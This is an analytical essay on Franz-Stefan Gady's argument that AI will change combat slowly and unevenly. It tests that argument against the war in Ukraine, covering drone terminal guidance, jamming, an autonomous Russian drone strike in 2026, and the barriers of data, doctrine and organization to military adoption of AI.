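# Franz-Stefan Gady's skepticism that AI will quickly transform combat

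## Who Gady is and what he claims about AI in combat

Franz-Stefan Gady is an Austrian military analyst who writes about the future of war and how armed forces prepare for it. According to his profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank he has also worked with, he has advised militaries in Europe and the United States on structural reform and high-intensity warfare. He is a former senior fellow of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, where he studied future conflict. Before that he worked at the National Defense University, the EastWest Institute and the Project on National Security Reform. He was also a senior editor and columnist at The Diplomat, a magazine about Asian affairs. He has done field research in Afghanistan, Iraq and Ukraine, and has been embedded with Ukrainian and Afghan soldiers, Kurdish militias and NATO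 troops. In 2024 he published a book in German, *Die Rückkehr des Krieges* ("The Return of War").

Gady doubts that artificial intelligence will transform combat quickly and expects the change to be slow and uneven. Military AI, in this debate, means any software that learns from data or reasons over it and that armed forces use for a military task, such as sorting surveillance images or guiding a weapon. Some well-placed people expect it to change war fast. David Petraeus, the retired US general, and his co-author Flanagan wrote in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) that autonomous warfare is already emerging in eastern Ukraine, and that machines will soon fight in units the size of a platoon or even a battalion, coordinating without human intervention. Gady set out the core of his argument against such forecasts in 2015, when he was writing about Chinese missiles, so readers have to work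 out which parts apply to AI.

### One drone strike, with more and less autonomy

Suppose a soldier wants to destroy a supply truck a few kilometres behind the enemy's front line, using a first-person-view (FPV) drone loaded with explosive. FPV drones are small and cheap, and their operators steer them by watching video from the drone's camera. The operator finds the truck, decides that it is a proper target and steers the drone into it. If the drone is controlled by radio, each of these steps depends on the radio link. Breaking such links is one purpose of electronic warfare, which involves jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio and navigation systems. In Ukraine, jamming routinely cuts drones off from their operators, according to *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education*. Both sides have responded with workarounds, including drones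 controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable and software that can finish an attack when the operator no longer can.

Terminal guidance is software of that sort. The operator still finds the truck and marks it on the screen. Computer vision, which is software that recognises objects in an image, then locks on to the truck and steers the drone over the last stretch, so jamming the link in the final seconds no longer saves the truck. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* describes how images of drones locking on to targets in this way have fed anxiety about killer robots. The debate that followed has tended to split between people who reject autonomous weapons outright and people who adore them.

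A fully autonomous drone doesn't need a person to mark its target. Someone launches it toward an area, and it searches for, chooses and strikes a target using software that has learned what targets look like. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* likewise defines lethal autonomous weapons by their ability to search for and engage targets without a human operator. Autonomy in general is the degree to which a weapon or vehicle carries out a task without a human directing it, so a drone can navigate entirely by itself while a person still chooses the target.

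Weapons at the far end of that scale now exist. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by a group of drones completely beyond their operators' control. Developers had trained the drones' software to target fuel canisters, and there were canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls this the first reported case of lethal autonomous weapons being used against civilians, though the civilians were not the target. The attack makes it hard to call full autonomy hypothetical, but a single attack in which at least one drone went badly astray is much weaker evidence about how soon ordinary units will fight this way, which is mostly what Gady is skeptical about.

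A working drone can change an army only through adoption, the process by which ordinary units get the training, supplies and organization to use a technology. Adoption includes rewriting doctrine, the agreed principles by which an armed force organizes and fights. Doctrine for autonomous drones would have to specify, for instance, who may launch them and how to keep friendly trucks out of the search area. Steckler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026, concluded that using such drones to full effect would require redesigning doctrine, force structures and training.

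There is also friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the accidents, errors, fatigue and confusion that make simple things hard in war. On the day of the strike, the battery may be cold, the operator may not have slept, and the truck may turn out to be a decoy. People have long hoped that technology would remove friction, a hope associated with the idea of a revolution in military affairs. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* defines such a revolution as the emergence of technologies so disruptive that they overtake existing military concepts and capabilities. A force that does not adopt them becomes obsolete.

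Many strategists thought the Gulf War of 1991 had brought such a revolution. Precision weapons disabled Iraqi command and control, satellite navigation let American armored divisions cross a trackless desert and surprise the Republican Guard, and the ground fighting took about 100 hours, as Military Strategy Magazine recounted in 2025. Kunertova and Herzog (2025) point out that people at the time credited networked technology and precision weapons with removing friction and uncertainty from war. They find similar narratives in the current debate about new weapons and argue that in Ukraine the gap between promised and actual performance has added to the fog of war.

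### The argument of 2015

Gady argued against this way of thinking in *‘The Fog of Peace’*, a February 2015 column for The Diplomat. The title comes from the military historian Sir Michael Howard, who compared preparing for the next war to sailing through fog by dead reckoning. The last war is the last known position, and the likely error grows as the navigator sails further from it. The fog lifts only when land is immediately ahead, which is probably too late.

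Gady wrote that most defense analysis, his own profession, is often a guessing game beyond the technical level, because only war can test how a force and its weapons will perform. He considered naval analysis especially weak because there had been so few sea battles in recent decades. As an example of bad guessing, he cited the years before the Second World War, when the French and British governments persistently overestimated the Czech, Polish and Italian armies and let those estimates distort their strategy. He blamed this partly on bad historical analogies, misread military cultures and a dogmatic officer class scared by the First World War.

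In a passage that other writers have picked up, Gady wrote that in "today's tech-crazed world" defense analysts tend to "overestimate the impact of technological changes and new innovations on warfare". His example was the American debate over China's anti-access weapons, the missiles, missile boats and submarines that might keep an opposing navy at a distance. He thought analysts focused so much on the size and technical capabilities of the Chinese forces that they neglected how China meant to fight.

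If nobody can know in peacetime how a new weapon will perform, analysts may underrate it as easily as overrate it, so Howard's fog doesn't by itself justify Gady's skepticism. The example from before the Second World War doesn't show that overrating is more likely, because the French and British misjudged whole armies, not new technologies. The column's skepticism depends on a separate claim about culture, that people who see technology as the cure for just about anything will also expect too much of weapons. That claim is plausible, but Gady mostly asserts it, and his only case is the debate about China.

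His colleague Ankit Panda replied the same month in *Sailing Through the ‘Fog of Peace’* (2015). Panda mostly agreed, and gave what may be a better example than Gady's own. From Algeria to Vietnam to Iraq, the side with the more impressive equipment lacked organization and strategy, and struggled against guerrillas. But Panda also defended the planners, arguing that it makes sense to pay people to study a missile that might destroy a multi-billion-dollar aircraft carrier or the whole country. Similarly, even someone who thinks AI will probably disappoint can have good reason to prepare for it if being wrong would be ruinous.

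### Premises, conclusion and scope

Set out in order, the argument of the 2015 column runs roughly like this:

1. Only war can test how an armed force and its weapons perform, so peacetime forecasts are largely guesses.
2. Analysts who live in a culture fascinated by technology guess too high when they judge new weapons.
3. A technology changes the outcome of a military confrontation only if the force that has it also develops new operational concepts and new organizational structures.
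4. Opponents respond. Gady quotes Hans von Seeckt, who led the German army between the world wars, to the effect that technology has always found a defense against the attack that technology made possible.

The conclusion is that new technology alone will not fundamentally influence who prevails. Seeckt's "always" is too strong, since a defense that arrives after the war doesn't help the loser. But the argument holds without it and depends mostly on the third premise.

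AI does not appear in the column, but applying the third premise to AI instead of Chinese missiles gives the forecast for which Gady is now known. Armed forces would have to rewrite their concepts and rebuild their organizations before AI could change results. Large institutions do that slowly and at different speeds, so some forces would benefit years before others.

Gady's claim concerns the outcome of a confrontation between armed forces, so a new weapon could win many single engagements without contradicting it. He held that training, morale, leadership and logistics still matter alongside changing weapons, and that all of these count only relative to a particular enemy. He had China chiefly in mind but extended the point to "other states", so he was not singling out Western bureaucracies. The column gives no timetable, which makes his position hard to refute, because "slowly" could describe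 almost any pace of change. A fair test has to measure how fast particular armed forces are adopting particular uses of AI.

### Immature, slow to spread, or indecisive

Skeptics about military AI make at least three claims and often conflate them, though each could be true while the others are false. The first is that the technology does not work well enough yet. The second is that it works but armed forces are slow to integrate it. The third is that it will not decide wars even after they have integrated it.

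Gady's own writing gives the least support to the claim that AI is immature, though readers could easily credit him with it. In 2018 Mark Gilchrist, an Australian Army officer, quoted Gady's "tech-crazed world" sentence in *Emergent Technology, Military Advantage, and the Character of Future War*, an article for The Strategy Bridge, and applied it to AI. The rest of that article is Gilchrist's argument. He warned that AI would depend on communications networks that an enemy could attack, that machine-learning systems could not explain their conclusions, and that AI might not be mature enough for many of the military purposes people imagined until 2060 or 2070, a date he took from Michael Anissimov. That date was decades too late for weapon guidance, as the Zaporizhzhia attack shows. His warning about networks has held up better, although jamming, which makes drones harder to use, has also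 become a reason to put more software on them.

Gady's 2015 column most directly supports the claim that armies absorb new technology slowly. He argues there that a technology will not do much to change the outcome if it arrives "without new operational concepts and new organizational structures". This implies that technology combined with those changes might affect the outcome, which is a real concession to the other side. An army that reorganized quickly around autonomous drones would be consistent with the 2015 argument, but it would be evidence against the expectation that armies rarely manage this. Adoption may also be slow partly because armies are at peace. Steckler says that a total war against an equal opponent would lower most of the barriers to adoption, although some technical and industrial problems would still take time to solve however much money was available.

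In *Israel’s Military Tech Fetish Is a Failed Strategy*, an essay for Foreign Policy dated 26 October 2023, Gady argued that technology fails to decide wars even in capable hands. He wrote it less than three weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October, before Israel's large-scale ground invasion of Gaza. The Israel Defense Forces had advanced missile defenses, stealth fighters and surveillance systems, a thriving technology sector to draw on and roughly $3.8 billion a year in American military aid. Gady argued that their sense of technological superiority had helped to blind them to the attack, and that it might put them at a tactical disadvantage in the coming fighting among tunnels and dense housing. He recalled that analysts had blamed a "cult of technology" for Israel's poor showing in Lebanon in 2006.

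The essay is good evidence that an advanced force can suffer a disaster. It is weaker evidence of the cause, because Gady also blames the prime minister's "strategic myopia and hubris", and a complacent government can ignore warnings from any source. The essay also doesn't show that Israel would have done better with less technology. Gady's remark about tactical disadvantage was a prediction when he made it.

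In May 2020, the IISS made a related argument specifically about AI. Keller (2020), in *artificial intelligence (AI) may fall short when applied to maneuver warfare*, summarizes it and credits the institute without naming an author, so it can't simply be attributed to Gady. Maneuver warfare aims to defeat an enemy by moving and deciding faster than the enemy can react, while attrition wears the enemy down through losses. The institute argued that AI could speed up operations but make them less decisive, leaving both sides in a more technologically sophisticated war of attrition in which the front moves little even though AI works and armies use it. Planners hoping for a repeat of the 1991 Gulf War might be disappointed.

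Gady's emphasis shifted between 2015 and 2023. In 2015 he argued that technology is insufficient by itself and that it misleads analysts. By 2023 he saw trust in technology as a danger to the armed force that owns it. The title of his 2017 column, "War Kills: Understanding Military Capabilities in Context", also suggests looking beyond the equipment. The standard he set in 2015 applies to his own views too. If only war can test how weapons perform, then what he and others have seen of drones and software in Ukraine should count for more than any general argument about technology, including the one in *‘The Fog of Peace’*.

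## What the war in Ukraine shows about drones and autonomy

One of Gady's clearest arguments about a new weapon in Ukraine concerns HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher whose guided rockets reach about 80 kilometres. By the autumn of 2022, it had a reputation for winning battles. Gady and Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian armed forces, disputed that reputation in a 2023 article for the IISS journal *Survival*. Low (2023) reposted the article as *The Reason Ukraine Has Benefited From a Strategy of Attrition*.

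Ukraine used HIMARS ahead of both of its big offensives that autumn. In Kharkiv province, its troops retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in under ten days, after 16 launchers had reportedly hit more than 400 depots, command posts and bridges over three months. Gady and Kofman gave more of the credit to months of artillery fighting that had worn the Russians down. Some Russian units there were at a quarter of their strength, better troops had gone south, and no reserves were left to close a gap. Conditions in Kherson suited HIMARS better, because the Russians had a river behind them and depended on a few bridges. But elite troops held the line there in high density, and the offensive became slow and difficult. Eventually 30,000 to 40,000 Russians withdrew in good order with their working equipment.

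So Ukraine had HIMARS in both places but broke through only where there were few defenders. The comparison is rough, and HIMARS did leave the Kherson garrison with only one bridge and some ferries for supplies, which must have made the city harder to hold. Gady and Kofman accepted that the rockets helped, mainly by shrinking Russia's advantage in artillery, but denied that the rockets had let Ukraine escape a war of attrition. Within months the Russians had moved their depots, hardened their command posts and put out decoys.

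### Why the front stopped moving

In July 2023, during Ukraine's summer offensive, Gady returned to the front with Kofman and two other analysts, Rob Lee and Konrad Muzyka. TWZ's *A Sobering Analysis Of Ukraine’s Counteroffensive From The Front* reproduced his 16 findings. He called the fighting "an infantryman's fight" of small units supported by artillery, in which soldiers measured progress in metres.

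The parts of the Russian defense reinforced each other. Mines slowed the attackers and forced them into narrow lanes. The Russians used surveillance to locate those lanes and hit whoever was in them with artillery and antitank missiles. To get through, an attacker has to suppress the guns, clear the mines and push infantry and armor forward at the same time. Gady saw Ukrainian units do these things one after another, which he considered the main cause of their slow progress. No single delivery of equipment would therefore fix the problem. Some assaults had failed under antitank missiles before they reached the first minefield. He thought most NATO-style armies would struggle even more than the Ukrainians did.

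*Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put Ukraine's average advance on the southern front at 90 metres a day during the peak of its offensive. In an essay carried by Kyiv Post, Valery Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's top commander, compared the situation to the First World War, when defenders had plenty of new weapons and attackers had few. Other analysts argued that drones had made the battlefield so transparent that anyone who massed troops would lose them. In December 2023, Gady replied in Foreign Policy's *How an Army of Drones Changed the Battlefield in Ukraine* that this new conventional wisdom needed qualifying, because bad coordination, late Western deliveries and Russia's willingness to take losses had also played a part. A few months later, he and Kofman warned in *Survival 66.1* (2024) against applying a Western style of maneuver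 to this war.

Gady's explanation has held up only in part. Drones have multiplied since 2023, and the front hasn't started moving again. CSIS (2025) calculated that Russian forces in parts of Donetsk province were advancing 135 metres a day. By August 2026, according to Daily Friend's *Ukraine a theory of victory*, units near Zaporizhzhia were talking of less than 100 metres a week, while accurate drones kept widening the no man's land between the armies. These figures cover different sectors and different attackers, so they don't amount to a trend, but they suggest that the people who blamed drones for the stalemate were more right than Gady allowed. Justin Bronk (2025), in *America’s Drone Delusion*, offers an explanation closer to Gady's, that neither side controls the air and that both lost so much armor and so many elite troops early on that neither has managed large-scale combined-arms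 maneuver since mid-2023. Yet Bronk, a skeptic about AI-enabled drones, also writes that small drones have fundamentally changed how infantry fights, which a technology can do without moving the front line.

### What visitors to the front learn, and what they miss

Gady travelled to parts of Zaporizhzhia province and the Donbas with what he described to TWZ as an informal research group, but he wouldn't say exactly where they had been. They looked at the terrain and talked to soldiers and commanders. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, work similarly on a larger scale. For RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, they spoke with people at every level from platoon upward and observed three assault units, two drone regiments and two brigades that were trying out new equipment.

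This kind of work picks up things that satellite pictures and official statements don't, such as quarrels between headquarters. But it has obvious gaps, because the visitors see one side of the war and meet only the units that agree to host them, which are probably not the worst ones. Secrecy prevents other people from checking the details. RUSI's own field notes, which The Republic of Agora (2025) republished, include a warning that they are "not an academic study". Hosts also have interests. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* points out that much of the data analysts use comes from drone units, which are always looking for more resources.

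Findings about the war also go out of date quickly. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* cites an estimate by Nick Reynolds of RUSI that technology at the front goes through a six-week learning cycle. The war of artillery and infantry that Gady saw in July 2023 had become a war of drones two years later. *Impressions from the field research trip to Ukraine* (2025), published by Rochan Consulting, the firm of Gady's companion Muzyka, gives another example. Until mid-2025, Russian drones had mostly targeted troops near the front line. Then Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, changed how they were used and eroded what the firm considered Ukraine's only remaining advantage. Rubicon owed much of that success to organization and tactics, which fits Gady's 2015 argument.

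### Drone casualties are not AI casualties

Estimates of the damage that drones do are high but vary. In *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, an August essay for Foreign Affairs, Schmidt (2025) and a co-author attributed 80 percent of Russian casualties and 90 percent of destroyed Russian tanks and armored vehicles to Ukrainian drones. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, discloses in the essay that he invests in companies supplying drones to Ukraine. In December 2025 Bronk gave a more careful estimate of up to 70 percent of casualties on some parts of the front. In January the Carnegie Endowment (2026) used an estimate of 70 percent for the war as a whole. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80 percent of enemy targets destroyed, rather than of casualties, by the end of 2025.

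The higher figures may be overestimates, because FPV drones film their own attacks and mines don't. RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) describes Ukraine's ePoints system, in which units submit footage of their kills and receive points to spend on more drones. If a mine stops a vehicle and a drone then destroys it, the drone crew has the footage. Still, even Bronk's figure would put drones ahead of every other weapon on those parts of the front.

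We can learn very little about AI from these percentages, though. Suppose drones cause 80 of every 100 casualties and software steers the last stretch of one in five of those strikes. AI would then have contributed to 16 casualties, and a person would have picked the target in nearly all of them. The one in five is only an illustration, but the real proportion is clearly well below one half. According to a press feature that circulates online as *Ukranian Drones*, drones under full human control remain far more abundant than semiautonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds.

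AI also helps to find targets, so counting guidance software alone would understate its role. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyzes video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, The Cipher Brief reports. It feeds them into Delta, the country's command-and-control system, where people check the targets and decide which to use ammunition on. A drone without guidance software might hit a truck that Avengers spotted. The same article warns that exhausted staff may approve whatever the system proposes. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* of November 2026, Noah Sylvia concluded that AI and automation have mattered less to Ukraine's successes than integrating systems and data under a strong authority.

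### Why jamming leads to autonomy

A jammer overwhelms an FPV drone's radio link with noise. When a drone dives on a truck, the operator needs the link most, but it tends to be weakest then because the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to any jammer the truck's crew has brought. Changing frequencies helps until the enemy jams the new ones.

Terminal guidance helps only if the software can recognize a target and lock onto it before the link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the distance at which it can do so has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two in ideal conditions. A jammer that reaches 500 metres would cut the link before the older software could lock on, but not before the newer software could. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three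 to four times as likely to succeed. One foreign volunteer, Jajcay, came home disillusioned with FPV drones because jamming defeated them so often. Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology, replied that he had been right at the time, but that the wide adoption of AI guidance had since largely solved the problem.

The enemy then attacks the drone's target recognition instead of its link. Crews hide the truck, change its outline or park a dummy beside it. CSIS notes that software can see through some decoys and camouflage that would fool a tired operator, but that developers have to keep giving it new pictures from the front as the enemy's tricks change. Simpler defenses work whether a person or software is steering the drone. The Pulitzer Center's *Killzone Donbas* shows engineers in the Donetsk region stringing nets over roads. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, observed in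 July that soldiers on both sides had become used to protecting themselves against FPV drones, partly with short-range air defenses. By then, Ukrainian units were experimenting with launching a longer-range drone, the Hornet, from weather balloons above the reach of those defenses.

Armies can also get around jamming with better links to their drones, which reduces their need for autonomy. Some drones trail fibre-optic cables, which need no AI and can be up to 20 kilometres long, according to The Dispatch. Russia also flew long-range drones by live video over Starlink, the American satellite network, until Ukraine restricted its access in February 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

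An advantage of this kind rarely lasts. The enemy takes apart crashed drones to study them, and the more damage a method does, the more effort goes into stopping it. Both sides also innovate quickly. A source interviewed in Kirichenko's *Ukraines AI drones hunt the enemy* saw "rough parity" between them, with Ukraine faster to adapt and Russia better at mass production. Gady had drawn the same lesson from HIMARS in 2023, when electronic warfare and air defenses were making its rockets less effective. He told TWZ that Russia would sooner or later find a countermeasure to other long-range precision weapons. But a weapon can remain useful after the enemy adapts to it, and a few months of advantage may be enough for an army that is ready to exploit them.

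Attacks on drone operators have joined jamming as a pressure toward autonomy. The Cipher Brief says one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its operators in a week, and places the loss in the context of Rubicon's campaign. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defense minister, wanted operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

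### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, using machines instead of infantry. The brigade said the attack took place at the beginning of the month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones*. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground FPV drones* reported that the brigade's spokesman described the attack on national television on 20 December without saying which day it happened. The fullest account is The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), which is based on interviews with officers of the units involved.

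The brigade's commander gave them a week to prepare. They worked out routes, checkpoints and radio channels, rehearsed three times, and moved the machines to their starting points two days before the attack. Fewer than 100 soldiers launched about 30 drones, including ground vehicles carrying machine guns or explosives, FPV drones, and large copters that dropped munitions. The attack took an hour or two. One ground vehicle got stuck in the mud, but Russian jamming brought down none of the drones. Infantry then moved in and secured the position, which Ukraine still held two months later.

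The only accounts of the assault come from the winning side, but nothing in them suggests that AI was the reason it succeeded. Each drone had its own pilot, no swarm software coordinated them, and the operation needed about three people per machine. The new part was the plan, which supports Gady's claim that technology needs new concepts and organization behind it. However, the brigade developed these in a week, so the assault is a poor example of slow adaptation.

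Infantry still had to take the ground at Lyptsi, which supports Gady's 2023 picture, but later events make that picture harder to defend. According to The Cipher Brief, armed ground robots held Ukrainian front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025, while operators controlled them from safe locations and crews reloaded them every 48 hours. In February 2026 Livingstone reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines were holding more and more of Ukraine's front line because the country was so short of men. Remote control has done more than AI to make this possible.

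### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The Russian attack of 6 July 2026, in which a drone aimed at a petrol station killed three people, comes much closer to full autonomy. Kramer, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, broke the story for The New York Times that August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, which comes from Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas to receive an operator's signals, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found that the drones carried Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars. One computer was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation, as well as code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

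The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They don't establish that the drones chose their own targets, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates would look the same. The claim that they did depends on the code, and therefore on what Ukrainian experts say about it. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The explanation is still plausible, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, that also lacked the parts for operator control and appeared to select its own targets.

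Russia apparently left the software a narrow choice. A person programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and the software was to pick out a propane tank on arrival. It failed because the drone couldn't get around a building near the station, The Insider reports. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, like Moffett, called the attack the first of its kind. In an earlier interview for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she had told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine. The attack accounted for a tiny share of the killing. ACLED, a group that tracks political violence, counted at least 95 civilians reportedly killed by Russian strikes that week in its *Ukraine war situation update* (2026).

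### How common autonomous targeting is in late 2026

Drones now routinely steer themselves to a target chosen by a person, but they still rarely select the target themselves. Meduza wrote in August that both armies had until then used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack. Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine was running tests in Crimea. The Cipher Brief also calls full autonomy rare. The main exception it gives is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. This job is comparatively easy to delegate because the target is a machine in the sky and a human would often be too slow.

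Some reports imply that autonomy has gone further. In *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion piece for The Straits Times that relies on other reports, Cory Alpert wrote that Hornet drones had struck supply routes around Mariupol in June "all without human intervention". He describes drones programmed to lock on to targets, which could mean ordinary terminal guidance. Trench Art describes Ukrainian drones with a six-foot wingspan hunting supply trucks autonomously up to 100 miles behind the front. If that is accurate, it is already becoming harder to distinguish tests from normal use.

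AI's progress in the war has been "uneven". Software guides the last kilometre of many strikes and finds thousands of targets a week, but it has barely begun to choose whom to attack. It is harder to call this progress "slow". Ukrainian developers started work on AI guidance in mid-2023, and according to Trench Art it took them more than two years to affect the battlefield noticeably. That is slow for a war with six-week learning cycles but quick for a new kind of weapon. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still described both sides as adding limited machine learning to their drones on the way to fully AI-powered ones, and the strike on Zaporizhzhia came thirteen months later.

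Armies at peace will probably take longer, but President Volodymyr Zelenskyy expects the pace in Ukraine to pick up. He has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

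## How data, training, doctrine and organization slow military AI

Gady's 2015 argument about concepts and organization concerned missiles, so it doesn't cover what is specific to AI, such as its need for data. Other researchers have written about much of this.

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of what slows the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organization GovAI, drew on that service and on interviews with people in the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defense technology industry and universities. Steckler sorts the barriers into eight overlapping groups and judges how hard each would be to overcome. These are one informed person's judgments, and the study doesn't measure how many months of delay each barrier causes. Steckler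 deliberately chose a hard case, and considers drones among the most difficult military uses of AI.

### Why war supplies poor data

Target-recognition software is trained on large sets of pictures that people have labeled. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The model then does well on scenes that resemble those pictures and less well on others. No one has as much data on tank battles as Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has on driving. Waymo's dataset contains more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and it still needs remote operators to help the cars in difficult situations.

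Lindsay (2023) generalized this argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Commercial AI succeeds because it has plentiful data, many opportunities to train and companies that obey the law. War is confusing, rare and lawless, so commercial success is a poor guide to how AI will perform in combat. Lindsay expected armed forces to use AI mainly in settings that are already orderly, and to add procedures to make other settings more orderly, which would create a great deal of administrative complexity.

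Lindsay also joked that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away, though the joke has held up less well than the argument. War is no longer rare for people who have been fighting for years along much the same front. Ukraine's drones film similar vehicles in similar fields every day, so they collect data in a fairly orderly setting. But that data may be of little use elsewhere. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* points out that people still have to modify and retrain drone models for new or complex environments. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, found no obvious data for training drone swarms for land combat.

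Some data gaps have mundane causes. A high-flying aircraft can find its way by comparing images from its camera with satellite images, but no equivalent library exists for an FPV drone flying just above the trees. The manager of Project Linchpin, a US Army program meant to supply AI to other programs, said in 2024 that the Army's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabeled. The Navy captures only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produce, according to an official quoted by Steckler. Secrecy makes these problems worse, because an army can't simply send classified footage to a contractor for labeling.

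Military AI also faces an enemy trying to defeat it, a problem Waymo doesn't have. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) note in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* that the enemy easily fooled the sensors American forces relied on in Vietnam. More recently, US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. Developers can retrain a model once they know about a trick, but fixing one problem can cause another. When engineers trained driverless cars on crash data, for example, the cars swerved so violently that they crashed more often.

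Another article in War on the Rocks credits Gady with explaining that offensives in Ukraine remain feasible if the attacker exploits weather and terrain that hamper drones. His point was not about AI, but rain, dust and smoke also degrade the cameras that guidance software depends on, so an attacker who waits for bad weather may gain an advantage over software as well as human pilots.

### Skill, trust and judgment

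AI might make up for the poor coordination Gady saw in Ukraine's 2023 offensive if it could replace the missing skill, but so far it has replaced only some of that skill. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, and one analyst estimated that at least 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. The US Army's new course on such drones lasts three weeks. More autonomy should reduce the number of pilots needed per drone, but a force with far more drones would need more engineers, maintainers and mission planners.

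According to a Modern War Institute review of Ben Connable's book *Ground Combat* (2025), Connable argues that ground fighting has changed remarkably little since the Second World War because units still break under stress and fear still shapes decisions at the point of contact. Gady's position is close to this. The argument applies less well to a trench held by an uncrewed, wheeled machine gun, although the people who bring up its ammunition are still subject to fear.

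Military personnel can trust AI too little or too much. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The delay was probably sensible. Without doctrine or training, the crew would have had to learn how the software behaved largely while under missile attack.

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine, the habit of deferring to its suggestions instead of judging them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that it will erode what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to take in a whole situation quickly. Officers develop that ability through practice, and they get less practice if software does the work. If headquarters all rely on the same models, there may be nobody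 left to notice what the models miss. In an August 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (CSET, 2026), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) raises concerns about what will happen to military judgment as the Pentagon builds more capable AI into both operations and training.

These worries are reasonable, but they don't explain slow adoption. Unlike distrust, which delays the use of AI, automation bias speeds it up and causes harm later. An army that trusted its software too much might adopt it quickly and fight worse, which is closer to what Gady wrote about Israel in 2023 than to the forecast that change will be slow.

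### Doctrine and rival services

Lindsay makes an economic version of Gady's claim about concepts and organization. AI needs complements to succeed as a substitute for soldiers, which is how people tend to think of it. Cars could replace horses only once there were suitable roads, repair shops and gasoline stations. For drones, the complements include rules for sharing airspace with helicopters and artillery, a plan for who uses which radio frequencies, and a supply chain for batteries. In Ukraine they also include catapults for launching larger drones. These catapults are scarce and break after about twenty launches.

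Armed forces have often taken years to provide complements like these. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, gives the example of laser-guided bombs, which worked in Vietnam well before they became central to American operations. Long testing, disputes between the services and slow changes to doctrine delayed their wider use. However, Kreps contrasts AI with earlier technologies and doesn't offer this history as a forecast.

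The US Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones is a good test of Gady's argument, because the idea had already worked. In Iraq in 2006, a task force teamed Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its commander said this raised the mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat the success with the Shadow, an aging surveillance drone. It treated the Shadow as an extra sensor for helicopter pilots, who were already too busy to manage one. The drone took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in winds that an Apache could handle. Units began deploying without their Shadows, but the Army kept the program until 2025. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

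The Army had the technology for all that time without developing a new way of fighting to go with it, as Gady would predict. Its slowness to drop something that didn't work was a separate fault. An army that commits to the wrong AI system could lose as much time as one that hesitates.

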